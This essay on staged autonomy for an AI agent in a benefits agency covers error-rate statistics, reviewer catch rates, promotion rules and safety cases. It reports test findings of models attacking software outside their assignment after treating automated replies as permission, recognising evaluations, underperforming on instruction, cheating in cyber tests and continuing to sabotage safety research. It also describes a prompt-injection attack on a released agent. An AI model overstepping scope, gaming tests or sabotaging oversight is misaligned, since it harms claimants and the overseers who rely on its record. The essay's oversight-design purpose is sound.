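Success rates per attempt can understate the risk from planted instructions when an attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Even at the higher rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. In a separate test of attempts to talk the model into giving harmful help, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. The benefits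 agency should score resistance to planted instructions the same way.

Reviewer overrides are also easy to misread, because a low override rate can mean either that the agent makes few errors or that reviewers miss many of them. Suppose officials refuse 1% of the agent's payment changes and every refusal is correct. If they catch 60% of its errors, the agent is wrong about 1.7% of the time, but if they catch only 20%, it is wrong 5% of the time. The agency therefore needs to know the reviewers' catch rate, which it can measure by adding deliberate errors to the changes they review.

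The slowest detection and recovery times matter more than the average. If staff stop the agent within ten minutes in nine drills but take eight hours in the tenth, the average is at most 57 minutes, even though the agent would have completed a full day's work in the tenth drill.

An average over all actions can hide the worst errors too. If the agent handled every read, letter and record update perfectly but got all 50 payment changes wrong, its success rate would be 10,000 out of 10,050, or 99.5%. The agent should therefore meet a separate pass mark for each type of action. Sure similarly keeps 12 separate scores because a useful agent may still be unfit for service if a high-risk control is weak.

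An agent looks more reliable when errors are counted per call than when they are counted per case. If it gets 99.9% of calls right, only about 99% of ten-call cases will be free of error. To keep 99.9% of those cases free of error, it would need to get 99.99% of calls right.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes serious errors at a true rate *p*, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, the agency can rule out the rate *p* with 95% confidence. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution to

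(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | Working days | Highest rate the agency can't rule out | Serious errors at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 333 | 3 a day |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 3,333 | 3 every ten days |
| 30,000 | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 300,000 | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every hundred days |

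After 1,000 clean cases the true rate may be far lower than three a day, but the agency doesn't yet have evidence of that.

The table's figures hold only if staff notice every serious error. If staff catch only a share *q*, the bound on the error rate becomes 3/(*qn*). At a catch rate of 60%, bounding the error rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 3/(0.6 × 0.0001) = 50,000 clean cases instead of 30,000.

Finding one serious error need not end the trial, but it makes the trial longer. It raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and finding a second raises it to about 6.3. An agency whose reviewers catch 60% of errors would need about 79,000 cases with one known error, or 105,000 with two.

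The agency also needs enough clean cases of each kind. If 2% of claims involve separated parents, 30,000 clean cases include only 600 such claims, enough to show only that their error rate is at most 1 in 200. Payment changes accumulate even more slowly. At 50 a day, the agency would need 600 working days to collect 30,000 and 1,000 working days, or four years, to collect 50,000.

Real cases are not fully independent either. In the extreme case, if claims arrived in groups of 20 from the same employer and the agent got either every claim in a group right or every claim wrong, 30,000 cases would be only as much evidence as 1,500 independent ones, and the bound would be 1 in 500. Staff should therefore spread the trial over many employers, landlords and weeks.

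The pass mark should depend on how much harm an error does and how well caseworkers do the same job. If caseworkers make a serious error in 1 in 2,000 updates, the agent would need only 6,000 updates with no serious error found to show that it is probably no worse, or 10,000 if 60% of serious errors are caught. Asking more of the agent may be justified because one fault in it can affect every similar claim on the same day, while caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. But a pass mark far above what caseworkers achieve could leave claimants with the more error-prone process.

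### Checking until the numbers look good

The rule of three assumes that the agency chose the number of cases in advance. Suppose managers instead check the results every evening and promote the agent after its first day without a serious error. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day and makes three serious errors a day on average has about a 5% chance of a clean day. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one clean day is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The managers would probably promote this bad agent within a month and cite 1,000 clean cases as justification.

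The simplest remedy is to fix the start date, the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand, and to count every case from the start date until that number is reached. If the agency wants to allow several attempts, it has to make each one harder to pass. With up to five attempts, it could allow each a 1% chance of wrongly passing an agent whose error rate is at the limit, so that the total chance stays within 5%. Each attempt would then take about 46,000 cases without an error, instead of 30,000, to bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has released a tool called optstop that ends a test when the estimate is precise or stable enough, which is safer than stopping when the result is favourable.

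When the agent makes a serious error, its developers may rewrite its instructions and argue that the error no longer counts. That may be fair if they have removed the cause, but the earlier clean cases also came from the old version. The agency should therefore either count both the error and those cases as evidence or exclude both.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Even an accurate count applies only to the conditions in which the agency made it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current agent evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They say the resulting gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

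The cases an agent handles change over time. If new rules on shared custody take effect in April, for example, the winter trial will not have covered them. The agency can then return only the affected claims to shadow mode and leave the agent's other permissions in place.

Attackers also improve, so evidence about security can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. A typical successful run by the newest model cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

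The test was easier for the models because AISI had turned off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, Engadget reported that the centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A benefits agency that tested its gateway against last year's attackers should therefore test it again.

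Success under supervision may not continue without it. If reviewers have been cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.8%, removing them would bring it back to 2%, even if the agent's behavior didn't change. The agency should therefore base its decision on what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it.

The agent may also behave differently once nobody is there to answer it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how AISI tested models before release in a simulation where they could attack software outside their assignment. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If the benefits agency replaced an official's answer with an automatic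 message, an agent with a good record of asking first might also take that message as approval.

### Behaviour under test

A model may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which AISI calls evaluation awareness. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent named the institute and inferred a human operator's identity despite initial countermeasures. An agent in the benefits agency's test sandbox might likewise notice that all the claimants' histories go back only a few days.

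The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. A model that recognises a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. Anthropic first gave roughly the second explanation for its models' attacks on real companies. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers told it to, but this isn't evidence that the model does so without being told.

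More realistic tests provide better evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell from those of real deployments. The benefits agency can get some of this realism by adding invented claims to the live queue and setting the gateway to block their effects. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend varying when evaluations take place, whether other agents are present and how much autonomy the agent has. If the agent behaves better on days when staff announce a test than on other days, the agency should disregard the results from the announced tests.

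The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and explains that cheating can make a model look more able than it is. An agent that finds the expected answers in its sandbox could complete 1,000 invented claims perfectly without applying a single benefit rule, so staff should read a sample of the agent's successes as well as its failures.

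### When the supplier changes the model

In the simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this activity, and it considers the main limit on its results to be that the models may have known they were in a simulation. The figures don't measure how often an agent would overstep while correcting addresses, but they show that one model's record can be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

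OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite trend. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, since the tasks were very different. OpenAI later added to its account of these tests that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

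An update can make an agent safer or less safe. In tests of whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage AI safety research, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 actively did so 3% of the time, Opus 4.7 never did, and Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, though AISI says these results need cautious interpretation. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, its head of safety systems told reporters. An agency that installs every update automatically depends on the supplier to catch such problems.

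Frequent updates also limit how much evidence an agency can collect about any one version of an agent. AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If updates came every three months, the benefits agency would have about 62 working days between them. If it needed 50,000 cases to rebuild its record after each update, that would take about 50 of those days, leaving about 12 to use the result.

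The agency should therefore require its supplier to keep each version available for at least a year, and run the new version in shadow mode while the old one continues to work, although the older version may be easier to attack. Some evidence remains valid after an update. For example, a drill in which staff restore the database from a backup doesn't depend on the model. But a more capable model may find a way around a gateway that stopped the previous one. Cuneo and colleagues accept earlier results only where the conditions behind them still hold, so the agency has to check each piece of evidence.

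### A promotion rule for the benefits agency

Suppose staff approve everything the agent does, and the agency wants to let it make ordinary record updates without approval. Of the 1,000 updates a day, 10 change bank details and 60 change an employment status that affects payments, so the new permission would cover the other 930. The agent must meet every requirement before it gets that permission.

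| Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Serious errors | None in 50,000 consecutive proposed updates, or one in 80,000, with the start date and the choice between the two fixed in advance |
| Reviewers | They catch at least 135 of 200 invented errors, which supports a catch rate above 60% |
| Out-of-scope attempts | Staff have explained every refused call, and the agent never tried to get round a refusal |
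| Planted instructions | Independent testers run 300 campaigns of 100 attempts each, and none causes a forbidden change |
| Stop and rollback | In three unannounced drills, staff stop the agent within 15 minutes and restore every record within a day |
| Delay | Each update waits two hours before it enters the official record |
| Staff capacity | Enough reviewers to resume approving all 930 updates within one working day |
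| Signatures | The accountable owner and the authorising official, both by name |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |

An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. Any official on duty may return the agent to an earlier stage when one of these events occurs, and the agent stays there until the agency completes a new review.

| Event | The agent returns to |
|---|---|
| It gets round a control without instructions to do so | The sandbox, with all live access withdrawn |
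| A planted instruction causes a forbidden change | Read-only use |
| Staff find a serious error in the daily sample | Approval of every record update |
| Staff fail a stop or rollback drill | Approval of every record update |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Shadow mode for the new version |
| The permission expires or a signatory leaves | Approval of every record update |

Meeting the first requirement would take about 54 working days at 930 updates a day. Staff review every update during that period anyway, so collecting the evidence adds little work. The 300 campaigns put an upper limit of 1% on the success rate for attacks of that kind. A real fraudster with better methods could succeed more often.

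A single serious error in the daily sample is a reasonable trigger because it is a fairly strong sign that something has become worse. Once the agent works alone, staff check only 50 updates a day. If they catch 60% of serious errors and the agent is at the limit of 1 error in 10,000, they would have about a 6% chance of finding one in 20 days. However, the sample can easily miss a decline. If the error rate rose tenfold, staff would still have only about a 45% chance of finding a serious error in the same period. Because promotion reduces the evidence available just as the agent gains authority, the agency should also investigate every complaint about a wrong record.

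Outside testers find things that developers miss. In 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product OpenAI had already released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a planted instruction, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. If separate teams had tested the software and the model, each might have passed its half. The benefits agency's testers should therefore have access to the whole system.

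The opinion article in FedScoop recommends similar conditions before an agent gets consequential powers: independent evaluation, rapid withdrawal of credentials and tested incident procedures. The decision need not be yes or no, since Sure also lists restricting the agent, requiring repairs and continuing to monitor it. For example, if the only serious errors involved separated parents, the agency could keep requiring approval for those claims and start a new count for the rest.

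### Security authorisation

A US federal agency needs a formal security authorisation before it runs an information system. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, staff first rate the harm a breach would cause. They choose controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, put them in place and have an assessor test them. The authorising official reads the security plan, the test results and the list of unrepaired weaknesses, and either accepts the remaining risk or refuses. Monitoring continues afterwards, and a significant change can require a new decision.

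Promotion to a new stage should count as a significant change even if the code is unchanged, because a system that can alter files poses a different risk from one that can only read them. The opinion article in FedScoop proposes an "authority statement" that lists an agent's credentials, network reach, data access and other powers, including what it may do without approval. The benefits agency could attach one to its authorisation, so that the official approves only the current stage.

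Agencies don't yet have a standard set of controls for agents. NIST is developing control overlays, which are ready-made selections of SP 800-53 controls with guidance for a particular kind of system, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. In 2025, NIST aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 financial year. As of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered an annotated outline for predictive AI but still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

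For now, an agency has to select its own controls from the catalogue. These cover least privilege, audit log protection, change control, penetration testing and system recovery, which together address much of the promotion rule. The catalogue helps less with wrong decisions. An agent that misreads the household rules and reduces a payment through the proper channel has not breached security, so it could satisfy every control and still cause hardship. The authorising official's signature covers security, so the accountable owner's has to cover the quality of the casework.

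Authorisation can also be too slow. The State Department's chatbot took about a year to be authorised, and an agency can't repeat that process for a new model every three months. It could instead authorise the gateway, the log and the other surrounding controls once, then do a shorter review of each new model.

### The safety case

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the safety case has to explain why an agent that meets the promotion rule's thresholds would be safe enough. For ordinary record updates, the argument could have three parts.

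| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely makes a serious error | The 50,000 updates | A new model or kind of case |
| The controls block forbidden actions | The independent attacks | An attacker with better methods |
| Staff can find and reverse errors in time | The drills and invented errors | Staff cuts, or errors that look correct |

AISI published a template in 2024 for a different kind of argument, in which a developer shows that a system lacks the ability to carry out cyber attacks. An agency can't argue this for GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capability OpenAI rates as critical. The case for using such a model has to rest more on the controls and staff.

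Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger. The benefits agency should have someone outside the project try to refute its safety case. That reviewer could mark each claim with one of the labels that Cuneo and colleagues use for an organisation's technical capabilities: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated.

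### Staged permits for cars and medicines

Cheng and colleagues compare the staged approach to the development of driverless cars. California, for example, has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering cars for public use. In October 2023, a car from the company Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it continue testing with one. An agency should likewise be ready to return its agent to an earlier, more supervised stage.

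The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, for which the rule of three gives the same answer.

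The analogy with self-driving cars fails in several respects. A crash is usually obvious, but a family may never learn that the agent applied the wrong rule to its claim. Some claimants will also try to deceive the agent, a problem that cars rarely face on the road. California grants permits to outside companies, whereas a benefits agency would be approving its own project, with a budget that may depend on the decision. Zheng and colleagues add that the familiar levels of driving automation tend to combine what a system is able to do with what it is allowed to do.

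Drug trials offer a better model for not acting too soon on good early results. An independent committee often examines the results at planned points, under rules that the investigators wrote before the trial began, and can recommend stopping the trial. The benefits agency could ask its auditors to do the same. But even though a medicine keeps the same composition after approval, rare side effects still emerge once millions of people take it. A trial may be a weaker guide to an agent's later behavior, because the agent's model may change several times in the following year.

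### Rare catastrophes

Critics can object that no agency will ever collect enough evidence about the actions that matter most. To show that no more than one in a million payment changes is disastrous, the benefits agency would need three million clean changes, which would take 240 years at 50 per working day. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates for safety-critical software. If an agency starts with no other information about a system, a thousand clean cases give it only about an even chance that the next thousand will be clean too.

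The objection is correct, so full autonomy should not be the goal of every deployment. Actions whose worst outcome is catastrophic should stay behind an approval gate, however good the agent's record. For payment changes, this takes the benefits agency 100 minutes of review a day. Since officials miss many errors, the agency also needs its fixed caps on payment cuts.

An agency can sometimes learn about rare disasters by deliberately recreating their causes in tests. Suppose one payment change in 1,000 involves a misleading document that could cause a disaster. If the agent handles 3,000 invented examples without a serious error, its failure rate on such documents is probably below 1 in 1,000, so these failures would probably affect fewer than one payment change in a million. This estimate holds only if the invented documents resemble the real ones, the agent does not recognise them as tests,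 and fraudsters do not start sending more misleading documents.

The agency can't practically approve each of 8,000 reads a day, so it has to rely on its limits on claims and calls to keep any disclosure small. It doesn't need an error rate for actions that no benefits case requires, such as deleting the claims database, because it can withhold permission for them.
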